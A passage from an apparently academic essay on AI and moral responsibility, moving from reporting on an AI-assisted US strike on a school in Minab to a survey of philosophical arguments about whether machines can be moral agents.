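How the school became one of them is much less certain, because the account comes mainly from officials who spoke anonymously to reporters about an internal Pentagon investigation. According to the Los Angeles Times, they described a series of small failures. Military intelligence still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst reportedly noticed changes there as early as 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The site was entered into Maven with its old classification, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first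 day. Preparing target lists used to take hours, but with Maven much of the work took several minutes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by roughly 90%, leaving one of ten people at Central Command. Nobody from those teams reviewed the site. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have caught the error.

The officials also said that some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. A Palantir spokesperson denied that the company was responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true, since the software may have worked as designed while staff relied on it for a check it wasn't built to perform. Palantir has since added a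 function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, according to a person familiar with the matter, and it has already caught some anomalies.

Maven also included Claude, Anthropic's language model. In June, Manson and Chang (2026), in *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in an interview that he did not know what role Claude or any other AI had played. He described Anthropic's principle as "a human makes the final decision" and said he thought the military had obeyed it. But Amodei could not see how the military used the model, so his statement is little evidence of how carefully anyone looked at the target. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has also said that humans keep the final authority over what to attack. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab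 school strike* (2026) concludes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently chose the school.

Even if a human made the final decision, the review may have been nominal. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but this does not show how long anyone spent on the school, since staff finalised targets in advance and many people worked at once. Studying the same record for longer would not have helped anyway, because the school was listed there as a military site. The reviewer needed other information, such as a recent satellite image or the analyst's note.

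The main official findings made public so far come from a fact-finding mission that the UN Human Rights Council created in 2022. In September 2026 it found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The report is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. According to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), the mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the US intentionally targeted a school building, which could be misread as saying that the US knew it was a school. The passages he quotes accuse the US of recklessness and of failing to verify the target, meaning that the attackers aimed at the building and should have known what it was.

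The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. According to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026), Cooper conceded in May that the Pentagon's inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile. The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, O'Connor reports, so outsiders cannot check the claim that staff relied too much on Maven.

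It is also hard to say how much difference the AI made. In 1988, without AI, the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Investigators blamed mistakes by overwhelmed personnel. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can speed up this kind of error.

Speed also has benefits. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), the US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan reports a general's claim that AI cut the time needed to get intelligence to aircrews from twenty or thirty minutes to two or three seconds. A crew under threat needs a warning immediately, but there is less reason to hurry when the target is a building that has been in place for years.

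### Whether people are owed a human decision

Better review would reduce mistakes, but Susienka thinks delegating decisions to software can wrong people even when it makes none. She argues that we owe one another *recognition respect*, Stephen Darwall's term for the respect people are entitled to simply as human moral agents. A judge who sends someone to prison for life shows this respect by understanding what the sentence means for that person and accepting the decision as her own. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight. A judge who merely reports a program's output does not do this, even if every expert would have passed the same sentence.

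Susienka also complains that a program judges people by statistics about others who resemble them, and says that probability tells us nothing about an individual case. This goes too far, because a doctor's prognosis also depends on what happened to similar patients, and a 90% chance of survival is a good reason to treat a particular patient. Her main argument does not depend on this claim, since a doctor can take a statistic into account and still endorse the decision for that patient.

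Susienka thinks people who delegate may lose something too. A judge who has to apply a law to actual defendants keeps facing the question of whether the law is just, but a judge who passes on a program's sentence can avoid it. Drawing on John Dewey, she worries that people with no part in decisions stop feeling responsible for their society. She concludes that there is a moral right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that public debate should settle which ones. She concentrates on relationships like that of doctor and patient, and treats weapons separately, partly because they often leave a person no time to take back control. The intensive-care case involves a doctor and a patient, but it also leaves little time to take back control.

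If the program saves nine more patients over a winter than the doctors would, honouring such a right means nine more deaths, and those patients might well have preferred the bed to the right. A hospital could let the program choose and have a doctor explain the choice to the family. Susienka would reply, correctly, that explaining a choice is not the same as making it. But a doctor with nineteen other patients can give each of them little recognition even when she makes every choice herself. The argument therefore supports hiring more doctors at least as strongly as it supports restricting the program.

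In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), John Danaher argues that the burden of tragic choices can be a reason to delegate them to machines. In a tragic choice, moral claims conflict, so whoever chooses must leave a serious claim unmet. If two patients equally need the last bed, a doctor who gives it to one fails the other, whose family may blame her although she could have done nothing better. According to Danaher, people cope with such choices in three ways: they convince themselves that there was no real conflict, pass the choice to somebody else, or make it and live with the consequences. Passing it to another person only moves the burden, but a machine does not suffer from having chosen. Delegating to a machine can therefore spare people guilt and unfair blame, as long as everyone accepts that sometimes nobody is responsible for the result. Danaher does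 not recommend this for every tragic choice, because taking responsibility also has value.

This argument does not cover the man in intensive care. He should have had the bed, and someone could have worked that out by checking with the laboratory, so his death was a mistake and not a tragic choice. Treating it as a tragic choice would excuse carelessness. A hospital also does not need a program when two claims are equal, because a lottery would spare the doctor just as well and the families would understand it. The argument is most useful when the claims differ but are hard to compare, as with a young patient who has a small chance and an old one who has a good chance. But somebody has to tell the program how to compare them, so the tragic choice passes to a developer or a manager. That person can make it calmly and consistently for everyone, but will never meet either patient, which is what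 Susienka objects to.

### Giving machines moral roles

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018), Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins objected to building machines that make moral decisions. They argued that developers should not sell such machines until machine ethicists, who study how to build ethical behaviour into machines, have given good reasons for doing so. Poulsen, Byford and colleagues replied on behalf of the field in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019). In this exchange, an artificial moral agent is a machine designed to behave ethically or to reason about ethics, whether or not it is answerable for anything.

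Van Wynsberghe and Robbins distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. Their example is Corti, a program that advises a person on whether a caller may be having a heart attack. Lives are at stake, but the human makes the decision, so Corti has no moral role. They fear that machine ethicists would see the transfer of moral roles to machines as inevitable.

Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, two of the machine ethicists who contributed to the reply, deny this. They say people may want to keep a human involved where they disagree about the ethics. They do consider it inevitable that people will build machines that act without supervision in ways that matter morally, and they think somebody has to make sure those machines behave well. They also find the term "moral role" ambiguous, because a machine could make ethical decisions and act on them while lacking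 the qualities that make humans responsible for what they do. The Andersons welcome that limitation, because they do not want machines that can act unethically and they want the blame to fall ultimately on the designers and builders.

Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that keeping machines out of disputed cases is also a moral choice. A society that kept autonomous cars off the road until everybody agreed about their ethics would have accidents that the cars could have prevented. As a compromise, Adam Poulsen proposes giving machines moral freedom only within situations that people have defined in advance. He would let a care robot adapt its behaviour to an elderly person who needs company, but he would keep ethical reasoning out of a surgical robot because a change of plan could injure the patient.

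Fabio Fossa, another contributor, argues that organisations do not choose separately whether to give a machine a moral role, because automating a task that requires moral agency when a person does it also delegates a moral role. This fits the hospital, whose managers removed a slow approval step without ever discussing moral roles. It also complicates the example of Corti, because if the person on the phone always follows the program's advice, Corti has the moral role in practice, whatever the official procedure. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's distinction therefore depends on whether the human review is genuine.

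The Andersons' plan for blame would be unfair to the hospital's developer if the developer could not reasonably have found the flaw, because the knowledge condition would then excuse the developer.

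## The case that machines are only instruments

On the instrument view, the program is not responsible for the man's death even if the developer, the managers and the doctor all have excuses, because any moral agency involved belongs to the people who make and use it. Some philosophical arguments for this view, if they succeed, rule out moral agency in every possible machine. Others apply only to machines that lack some ability, and still others only recommend a way of treating machines.

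### Himma's criteria for moral agency

The philosopher Kenneth Einar Himma set out what he regards as the standard account of moral agency. On this account, acting requires mental states such as beliefs and intentions, so a dog is an agent but a tree is not, because growing leaves is not an act. Tolmeijer and colleagues quote his definition of a moral agent as an agent that can also choose freely, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand and apply moral rules correctly in paradigm cases. Paradigm cases are clear ones that anyone who grasps the rule will get right.

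To choose freely, an agent must at least be the direct cause of its own behaviour. A man injected with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry does not freely choose what he does next. A moral agent must also understand moral rules, which requires concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", a grasp of basic principles, such as the one against harming people who have done nothing to deserve it, and the ability to recognise the facts that make a principle apply. Someone who knew that killing was wrong, but did not connect this with pointing a loaded gun at a person's head and pulling the trigger, would not meet this standard. The standard is modest, since a person can be hopelessly confused about euthanasia and still meet it.

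The hospital's program is far from being a moral agent, because it calculates a score without any concept of what anyone ought to do. A language model is a harder case, since it will readily explain why it is wrong to set fire to someone, one of Himma's paradigm cases. The dispute is therefore about whether it *understands* the rule, and whether it has beliefs or makes choices at all.

Himma thinks that each of his conditions for moral agency presupposes consciousness, though none mentions it. He argues that praise and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can feel something like pride or shame. If he is right, a computer would have to be conscious to be a moral agent.

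### Behaviour without an intention

In *Computer systems* (2006), Deborah Johnson argued that computers are moral entities but not moral agents. She begins with the conditions that behaviour must meet to count as action. There must be an agent with mental states, one of which is an "intending to act". The agent must do something outwardly, its internal states must cause what it does, and this must have an effect on someone whom it can help or harm. Computers, she thinks, meet every condition except the one about mental states. When a computer sends a signal that switches off a life-support machine, its internal states cause an outward event that harms a patient. Her argument can be put as follows:

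1. A moral agent must be able to form an intending to act, which arises from its freedom.
2. Computers cannot do this. They are directed at particular results only because designers and users have directed them.
3. Therefore, computers are not moral agents.

To explain the first premise, Johnson imagines two men, John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires. Each believes that Mary is about to do something terrible, wants to stop her and has a gun within reach. John shoots and Jack does not. The difference, according to Johnson, is that John formed an intending to act and did so out of his freedom. She admits this freedom is somewhat mysterious, but thinks morality makes no sense without it.

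Johnson does credit computers with *intentionality*, the philosophical term for being directed at something. A search engine is set up to turn words into results because its designers made it that way, and it does nothing until a user types. Her simplest example is a landmine that kills a child many years after a battle. Nobody intended to kill that child, but the mine is in that field and explodes when stepped on because of what its designers and some soldiers intended. She takes the same view of a program that breaks into computers across the internet and learns which methods work best. Its designer and user may no longer know exactly what it is doing, but for Johnson this only means that they took a risk. Likewise, nobody in the hospital chose the rule about blanks, but people chose to let a program find its own rules in old records and then to let its output take effect.

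The first premise is the weak one. If nothing else about John explains why he fired and Jack didn't, his shot looks like chance, and chance does not make anyone responsible. Fischer and Ravizza's account of control avoids this problem, because a way of making decisions can be responsive to reasons whether or not it is deterministic. But then a machine might have that kind of control too. Johnson considers the suggestion that some neural networks, the type of program behind most modern AI, are non-deterministic as people are. She replies that we cannot know whether the two are alike in the respect that matters. That would justify suspending judgement, yet she concludes that computers can never be moral agents.

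Her point about people is much stronger, and it does not depend on the conclusion about machines. People who release a program can be responsible for what it does even if its behaviour is unpredictable. This would be true even if the program were a moral agent, just as an officer can be responsible for an order that the soldiers chose to obey.

### Ends that somebody else chose

A tool is for something, and its maker usually decides what. This suggests an argument that doesn't depend on Johnson's idea of freedom:

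1. A moral agent's ends must be its own.
2. The ends of a designed system are the ones its makers gave it.
3. Therefore, a designed system is not a moral agent.

Véliz (2021) argues in *Moral zombies* that an algorithm cannot ask whether its objective is worth pursuing. Some American for-profit colleges sell expensive degrees that are worth very little to their students, and use algorithms to find potential customers in the poorest postcodes who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. A human recruiter might come to think it wrong to prey on such people and resign, but the algorithm cannot. Véliz also says that a killer robot cannot think about the consequences of its killing and become a pacifist.

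But these examples concern what a system can do with its ends, while the second premise concerns where those ends came from. People do not choose their first ends either, since evolution supplies some and parents supply others. A woman whose parents raised her to be a doctor can still make that end her own if she has thought about it and could have given it up. Hardly anyone would have ends of their own if an end given by someone else could not count. If being able to examine and revise an end makes it one's own, we cannot conclude that a system lacks its own ends just because somebody designed it.

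A defender of the argument could say that parents only influence a child, whereas developers specify what they want and adjust the system until they get it. That makes developers more like the person with the syringe in Himma's example. However, the drugged man has an excuse because he cannot resist the impulse. If the drug had merely made him irritable, he would have to answer for what he did, even though someone else caused the irritation. So in this example, too, the man's responsibility depends on whether he can resist.

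Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, compare current AI systems to people formed by an oppressive upbringing. Training imposes values that the systems cannot critically revise. Philosophers disagree about whether a person is autonomous if she sincerely endorses values that oppression instilled in her, but few would deny that she is a moral agent. Véliz herself notes that enslaved people can be morally responsible, and that someone who imitates others instead of following her own convictions is still a moral agent, though a less admirable one. The comparison therefore counts against the full autonomy of AI systems more than against their moral agency.

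The argument from design works against the hospital's program because the program has no means of examining its objective, so it would not work against a machine that could question its own ends.

### Whether AI agents have pre-programmed objectives

Formosa and colleagues also deny that current AI systems are agents in even the most basic sense. On their account, the systems only appear to pursue goals. Their standard for basic agency is a bacterium, which keeps itself alive by continually adjusting its course towards nutrients and away from harmful substances. AI systems, they say, operate within "the rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives", and large language models depend on static data and do not adapt to new contexts.

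The description suits the hospital's program but fits the AI agents of late 2026 badly, because "pre-programmed objectives" covers several different things. During training, developers choose a numerical measure, such as how well a model predicts the next word or how highly a grader rates its answers, and an automatic process adjusts the model to score better. The finished system need not use this measure, and what it has learned to pursue may not be what the developers wanted. The particular task comes later, usually from a user who describes it in ordinary language. The agent may then take intermediate steps that nobody specified. To find a patient a bed, for example, it might message a ward, learn that the bed has gone and try another hospital.

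Such a system can also adapt. The underlying model usually stays the same during a task, but the result of each step becomes part of the text the model uses to work out the next step. Some AI agents also keep notes from one task to another. This behaviour is more flexible than anything a bacterium does, and a bacterium, like the system, cannot revise its ends.

Formosa and colleagues define agency partly in terms of self-maintenance. The bacterium may die if it swims the wrong way, whereas most AI agents lose nothing when they fail. This difference is real, but its moral importance is unclear, since a man who no longer cared whether he lived could still keep or break a promise.

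Their doubts about autonomy are more convincing. An autonomous agent, in their view, can reflect on its values and revise them, has a worthwhile range of options, and has attitudes such as self-respect. They illustrate the need for options with Joseph Raz's example of a man trapped in a pit, whose only choice is whether to drink a drop of water now or later. A language model can produce the sentence "I respect myself" without respecting itself. And when a user gives an AI agent a new task, the agent's goal changes, but the agent has not itself reconsidered anything. An agent can therefore pursue a goal flexibly and still be unable to question it, which was Véliz's complaint about the recruiting algorithm.

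Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, grants language models agency in a thin sense but denies that they can be responsible. List and Pettit, whose definition was meant to cover organisations as well as people, count something as an agent if it represents its surroundings, has motivations, and acts to bring the surroundings into line with them. Dai thinks a capable language model could meet this definition. The numbers set in training and the current state of its calculations represent things, the user's prompt and any later training supply the motivation, and it acts by producing text. But List and Pettit also require a responsible agent to have control over which option it takes. Dai argues that AI systems fail this requirement because they may represent the judgement that one option is better without being able to take it. This argument is persuasive for a chatbot that only comments on a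 dilemma, but less so for an AI agent that can carry out the option itself, for example by booking a bed.

Formosa and colleagues leave open the possibility of future artificial moral agents. They imagine a toaster that turns on a warning light because it has worked out that it ought to warn people about the heat. The toaster would still be too limited to count as a moral agent, but a system that could weigh moral considerations across a wide range of new situations might count as a limited one, even without consciousness. Such a machine could act wrongly, but since they think only conscious beings can be moral patients, it could not itself be a victim of wrongdoing.

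### Moral zombies

Véliz thinks that an unfeeling moral agent is impossible. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves just like one but has no experiences. *Moral* zombies give to charity and betray people as we do, without any sympathy, guilt or pleasure. Véliz accepts that we can imagine such creatures doing good and harm, but then hurricanes do harm as well. She denies that they could be moral agents. Algorithms, in her view, resemble them in part, because they take over some human decisions and feel nothing. Her reasoning is roughly this:

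1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. Only a being that values things can act for moral reasons.
3. Only a being that can feel can value things.
4. Algorithms feel nothing.
5. Therefore, algorithms are not moral agents.

Véliz admits that she cannot prove the fourth premise, but she cannot prove that rocks feel nothing either, and she puts the burden of proof on those who think algorithms feel. The third premise is more controversial. In one of her examples, a woman asks a moral zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason if it has never felt pain. Feeling might be necessary to understand the reason, to care about it, or to be a fit target of blame for ignoring it, and each possibility needs its own argument.

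Véliz holds that moral understanding requires experience of some pain, but not of every kind. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour if they know what some other pain is like. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, replies that moral understanding depends less on experience than it seems to. People understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although they cannot imagine what its suffering is like. A being that had never felt pain could know that those in pain want it to stop, that pain affects what they do, and that causing it is bad. It could explain why a certain act was wrong and apply the explanation to a new case. Semler concedes that the people in such examples all have some experience to draw on, and that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so the argument is partly speculative.

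Someone blind from birth can learn which colours clash and choose decent curtains, but she has to take other people's word for it. An unfeeling machine would likewise have to take our word that suffering is bad. Its understanding would be second-hand, which is worse than ours but better than none. Much of morality also depends less on sensation. One can see why it is unfair to give a hospital bed to a friend ahead of a sicker stranger without knowing how either of them feels.

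Véliz also objects that algorithms follow proxies for morality. For example, a programmer might tell a robot not to make people cry, but this rule would fail when a child needs a vaccination. The objection is reasonable for many actual programs, but it does not apply to moral zombies, because by definition they would vaccinate the child whenever we would.

Her argument about caring is better. She follows David Hume, who held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally and that some passion has to supply the motive. Semler answers that a desire need not be a feeling. Someone who wants a marker to write on a whiteboard may look for one without any sensation of wanting it. In the same sense, a machine might want other people to be well off. It is hard to say whether that would amount to caring about them, and it may depend on what the machine did when their welfare conflicted with its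 other goals.

Véliz cites psychopaths as evidence that intelligence is not enough for moral agency, because they can discuss moral arguments but feel no remorse. Semler suggests that psychopaths may be moral agents, just bad ones. They are also hard to use as evidence that moral agency requires sentience, which Véliz defines as the capacity for pleasure and pain, because psychopaths feel both. If they are not moral agents, it is because they lack concern for others, and their case does not settle whether that concern has to be felt.

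Feeling matters most clearly for punishment. Véliz says that locking a robot in a cell might put on a good show, but would not punish something that does not value its freedom. Semler agrees that some ways of praising and blaming would be out of place for an unfeeling agent, but thinks it could still *deserve* praise or blame. It could recognise that it had done wrong, say why, and offer the victim compensation. Accountability, in a demanding sense, involves sanctions, and it is hard to see the point of sanctions against something that cannot mind them. Answerability instead requires that a machine be able to give the reasons on which it really acted. Véliz gives good grounds for denying that an unfeeling machine could be accountable in that demanding sense, but she has not shown that it could not be answerable.

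### Responsibility in the wrong place

Véliz has a practical worry as well. If people blame algorithms, those who designed, commissioned and audited them will escape, and others will learn that they can afford to be reckless. Johnson fears that talk of machine agency encourages people to think of technology as something that develops by itself and that nobody can steer. In *Just an Artifact* (2011), Joanna Bryson and Philip Kime develop a similar concern into a case for treating AI as one more human product:

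1. People design, commission and operate AI systems, and the real danger is that the people in control will misuse them, through carelessness or malice.
2. Treating the systems as moral agents distracts us from that danger.
3. Therefore, we should treat them as artefacts and not as moral agents.

Bryson and Kime also explain why people are tempted to treat machines as more than instruments. Humans used to compare themselves mainly with other animals, so they came to regard language and reason as the essence of being human. A machine that uses language then seems to be one of us, and we credit it with the rest of human psychology, including the desire for power. But the chess program Deep Blue could beat most people at chess without containing any representation of power. Self-copying programs like the Internet worm, which spread widely in 1988, often take over a computer's processing time,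 but according to Bryson and Kime they no more intend to beat other programs than a bomb intends to destroy a city.

An obvious reply is that a belief can have bad effects and still be true. Perhaps some machine is a moral agent, but it would be unwise to say so. People also don't have to divide up a fixed amount of blame. If two people rob a bank together, each can be fully to blame, and neither is less guilty because the other is a moral agent. So the second premise needs evidence about how people react when someone describes a machine as an agent.

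Bryson and Kime answer the point about truth by treating ethics largely as a means of holding societies together. They think we are partly free to decide how to treat a new kind of thing when it appears, and should therefore choose the standard that disrupts existing ethics least. They would call AI a tool of creativity and reserve the word "creator" for the people who design or operate it. This is sensible advice about roles that societies assign, such as who owns a song or who pays for an accident. It cannot settle whether a machine understands a reason, because people cannot decide that by choosing a standard. This defense makes the instrument view a policy, which its supporters would have to reconsider if machines changed enough.

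The policy also would not be enough to protect anyone. Bryson and Kime mention card companies whose programs flagged unusual purchases for human officers, who telephoned the customer. They thought this was a responsible way to fit AI into existing practice and saw no reason to expect a disturbing jump. The hospital had a similar check but dropped it because it was slow, even though its managers may have thought of the program as a tool all along.

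### Brey's moral factors

Thinking of something as a mere tool can make it seem morally neutral. Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, wants to avoid this mistake without calling tools agents. Bruno Latour had called them agents, pointing out that a police officer, a road sign and a speed bump can all enforce the same rule about driving slowly. Johnson herself, in a 2004 paper with Thomas Powers, was willing for practical reasons to call artefacts moral agents, although responsibility stayed with the people behind them.

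Brey judges these proposals by their usefulness. A good concept draws attention to something important without hiding something else important. Calling a speed bump an agent reminds us that it affects how people behave, but hides the fact that it has no beliefs or desires. Only the designers and traffic planners intended cars to slow down. Brey adds that we can argue with a person, whereas we can only build, alter or remove a speed bump. That contrast was clearer in 2014 than it is now, since people can argue with a language model and it will often change its answer, though not necessarily because the argument was good.

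Brey's alternative is to call anything that helps to determine a moral outcome, or that influences how people behave morally, a *moral factor*. People, objects and organisations can all be moral factors. A factor is positive or negative relative to a moral principle, and it can be intentional or accidental. If the principle is that drivers should go slowly, a speed bump is an intentional positive factor, while a pothole that happens to slow the traffic is an accidental one. He proposes a "structural ethics" that studies networks of these factors and how to rearrange them. It would supplement individual ethics, which appeals to people to change their conduct.

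Judged by the principle that hospital beds should go to those who would benefit most, the override button was an intentional positive factor and the program's rule about blanks was an accidental negative one. The doctor's nineteen other patients were also a negative factor, because they left her little time to use the button. A structural ethicist would recommend marking missing results on the list or restoring the approval step for those patients, and could do so without first deciding whether the program is a moral agent. But identifying the factors does not settle how much blame each person deserves, and Brey assigns responsibility only to human beings. If everyone involved had an excuse, we could use his scheme to explain the death in detail but could not hold anyone responsible for it.

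Brey allows that some intelligent systems may come to deliberate about right and wrong, and that people may expect them to meet moral standards. He would call these systems "quasi-moral agents" because they would lack free will and the capacity for pleasure and pain, and so could not be morally responsible. He relies on Johnson and Himma for this claim, so his conclusion is no more secure than theirs. The idea of a moral factor does not depend on that conclusion. Even if the program had been a full moral agent, the hospital would still need to know how the late laboratory, the missing approval step and the doctor's workload contributed to the man's death.

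## The case that machines can be moral agents

Brey kept the word "agent" for beings with beliefs and desires. Ten years earlier, in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) proposed a concept of moral agency that requires neither. They called their approach "mind-less morality" because it lets people evaluate what a program does without first settling whether it has a mind. Several later writers returned to a more demanding concept and argued that a machine could meet it, though they doubt any has yet.

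### Agents at a level of abstraction

A level of abstraction is a choice of features, or observables, to look at when describing a system. A nurse who watches the hospital's program sees patients' files, scores and beds. The developer also sees the calculation that turns a file into a score, while an electrical engineer might see only voltages. All of them can describe the program accurately. Floridi and Sanders hold that whether something is an agent depends on the level at which we describe it, and that this is true of people as well. Someone who observed only the mechanical workings of a human body would find no agent there. (They applied the same method to Turing's test for machine intelligence and to quantum physics in *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (2004).)

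The state of a system is the set of values that its observables have at a given moment. At a chosen level, a system counts as an agent if it meets three criteria:

1. *Interactivity*: it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
2. *Autonomy*: it can change its state without a stimulus.
3. *Adaptability*: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

An agent is a moral agent if its actions can do good or harm. To evaluate those actions, we set a threshold on the variables we observe. The agent is good if all its actions stay within the threshold and evil if any of them violates it.

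The hospital's program is interactive, since a new file changes the ranking. It is autonomous if it re-ranks the patients even when no new information arrives, but not if it only responds to new files. Its adaptability is more doubtful. The program's rules changed while it learned from the old records but stay fixed on the ward, so a nurse who watched it for one night would not see an agent. If it retrained itself every month on the hospital's new records, somebody who watched it for a year would see it adapt and so would see an agent.

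Suppose it does qualify. We could then set a threshold that no assignment may waste more than five percentage points of survival, compared with giving the bed to whoever would have gained most. If the bed would have raised the man's chance of survival by 40 points and the woman's by none, giving it to her wasted 40 points, and the program is evil. But this calculation uses facts that were not in the file. At a level that includes only files and scores, the program gave the bed to the patient with the highest score, wasted nothing and is good. The standard is also so strict that hardly any doctor would meet it, because one bad assignment makes the program evil even if, over the winter, it saves nine more patients than the doctors would have. A threshold on the winter's total would be fairer, but somebody would need a moral theory to choose it.

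Floridi and Sanders separate accountability from responsibility. They call a machine accountable if it is the source of a good or bad action, a much weaker sense than Watson's, in which being accountable means being open to blame. They deny that such a machine is responsible, because it lacks the psychology that would make blame appropriate. The separation is useful in practice. If a trading program begins to ruin its owner's clients, somebody should trace the losses to it and switch it off, and can do so before anyone has worked out which person, if any, deserves blame.

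However, the definition counts a great many things as moral agents. A thermostat that learns a household's habits responds to the temperature, turns the heating down at night by itself and revises its schedule as people come and go. If it lets an old man's flat get dangerously cold, it is an evil moral agent by this definition. Floridi and Sanders accept this consequence of their approach, which also lets them count animals and organisations as moral agents. Semler calls such accounts "highly revisionary", with good reason, as nobody can ask the thermostat to consider the old man. Knowing which adaptive systems cause harm is useful. But Johnson could agree with all of this, since she denied only that computers form intentions, and Brey's term "moral factor" can identify these systems without suggesting that a thermostat has duties.

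*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses levels of abstraction to argue against the conclusion that computers are moral agents. A program may seem adaptable to a user who cannot see its code, while its designer can see that its rules never change. According to the paper, a system that cannot change its own rules is not a moral agent, and its designer is fully responsible for what it does. Floridi and Sanders can ask why the designer's level should decide whether a program is an agent, when we don't use a brain surgeon's level to decide whether a person is one. The claim about full responsibility is also too strong, because the hospital's developer could inspect every number in the program and still not know that a blank counted in a patient's favour.

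### Robots and guide dogs

Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, builds on this work but asks for more than adaptive behaviour. He thinks a robot is a moral agent if it meets three conditions at a reasonable level of abstraction. It must be autonomous, in the engineer's sense that nobody is directly controlling it, which rules out remote-controlled machines such as the Predator drone. Its behaviour must be so complex that we can explain it only by ascribing an intention to do good or harm. And its behaviour must make sense only if we suppose that it has a responsibility to somebody. A future robot carer that acts as if it believed it had a duty to its elderly patients might meet all three conditions. It need not actually hold that belief or be conscious.

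Sullins defends this view against Selmer Bringsjord, who used a robot called PERI to argue that no robot will ever be a moral agent. PERI either holds on to a globe, which represents doing good, or drops it, which represents doing something bad. Its program determines which it does, and adding a random element would make the result random but still not free. Sullins replies that culture, education and brain chemistry shape people's choices too, so by this argument people would not be moral agents either.

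The reply is fair, but Sullins's own conditions depend on how much the observer understands. A nurse might explain the death by saying that the program wanted to keep the bed for someone sicker. The developer, having found the rule about blanks, could explain it without mentioning wants. If a program could be an agent because an observer didn't understand it, it could stop being one once someone explained how it works. Sullins asks for a "reasonable" level but doesn't explain what makes a level reasonable.

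Sullins uses guide dogs to question the assumption that any technology is just a tool. He counts dogs as a technology because people have bred them for human purposes for thousands of years. When a guide dog leads its owner safely across a road, we praise the dog as well as the trainer. Sullins offers two possible explanations. The first is that anything that performs its function well shares the moral value of what it helps to do. The second, which is bolder, is that dogs have wants of their own and enough autonomy for some small responsibilities. Only the second supports moral agency, since the first would also apply to a good white cane. He admits that no robot is as capable as a guide dog, but thinks some robots are more like guide dogs than hammers.

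In *Probing Networked Agency*, Balogh (2019) accepts that the dog bears some responsibility but denies that a robot could. Dogs have a temperament before anyone trains them, as the differences between breeds show, whereas people make a machine's entire nature. She argues that only a being whose nature people did not impose can be morally responsible. She answers the objection that some machines learn by saying that they learn only in the way their programmers laid down. She also quotes Johnson and Mario Verdicchio's claim that people have complete knowledge of how a robot's circuits work.

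Someone can know the circuits completely without knowing what a trained model has learned, as the rule about blanks shows. Breeds are also an awkward example, because breeders produced many of the differences on purpose. Balogh says that breeders only modify what already exists, but developers also start from something that exists when they train a program on eight years of hospital records. An independent nature is not enough for responsibility either, because wolves have one and nobody holds them responsible for killing sheep.

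Like Véliz, Balogh fears that culprits could shift the blame to machines. For instance, a man might hijack his wife's self-driving car to kill her for the insurance, then blame the car. But a man who sets his dog on his wife is still to blame, even if dogs have the responsibility that Balogh gives them. The main weakness of the comparison with dogs is that people praise a guide dog mostly to encourage it or show affection, and hardly anyone would expect a bad one to explain itself.

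### Companies as artificial agents

A company is a more promising comparison, because people do demand explanations from companies. List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that companies and AI systems are both non-human agents, and that if one kind can be responsible, so in principle can the other. His argument that some organisations are agents runs as follows:

1. We cannot explain what some organisations do without treating them as agents with aims.
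2. If we need to ascribe a property to something in order to explain its behaviour, we have a provisional reason to think it really has that property.
3. Therefore, we have a provisional reason to think that these organisations really are agents.

Physicists have the same kind of reason to believe in gravity. An opponent such as Porter would say that "what a company believes" is only shorthand for what its members believe. List points to formal results about group decisions, some from his own work with Pettit, which show that a group's beliefs can differ from its members' beliefs. Suppose a hospital's board will let bed assignments take effect automatically only if three conditions hold, and it votes on each condition separately.

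| | The program is more accurate than doctors | Doctors will have time to check the list | Staff can take over if the program fails | Assignments should be automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second member | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Board, by majority on each condition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each condition gets two votes out of three, so the board adopts a plan that none of its members supports. The decision still depends entirely on the members' votes, but nobody could discover it by asking them what they think of the plan.

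List concludes that agency can exist in biological, electronic or social "hardware", and he describes companies as AI systems made of people. An AI system is more independent than a company in one respect. The attitudes of a company's members determine the company's attitudes, whereas designers only influence a machine, much as parents influence a child who grows up to be a separate person.

List argues that to be fit to be held responsible, an agent must also meet conditions of judgement, knowledge and control, much the same as those he and Pettit set for organisations. A company may qualify if it has procedures for judging what is permissible, such as an ethics committee, and if outsiders can give it reasons and get reasons back. Pettit calls such an agent "conversable". List thought existing AI systems fell well short of these conditions but saw nothing in electronic hardware that would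 prevent a later system from meeting them.

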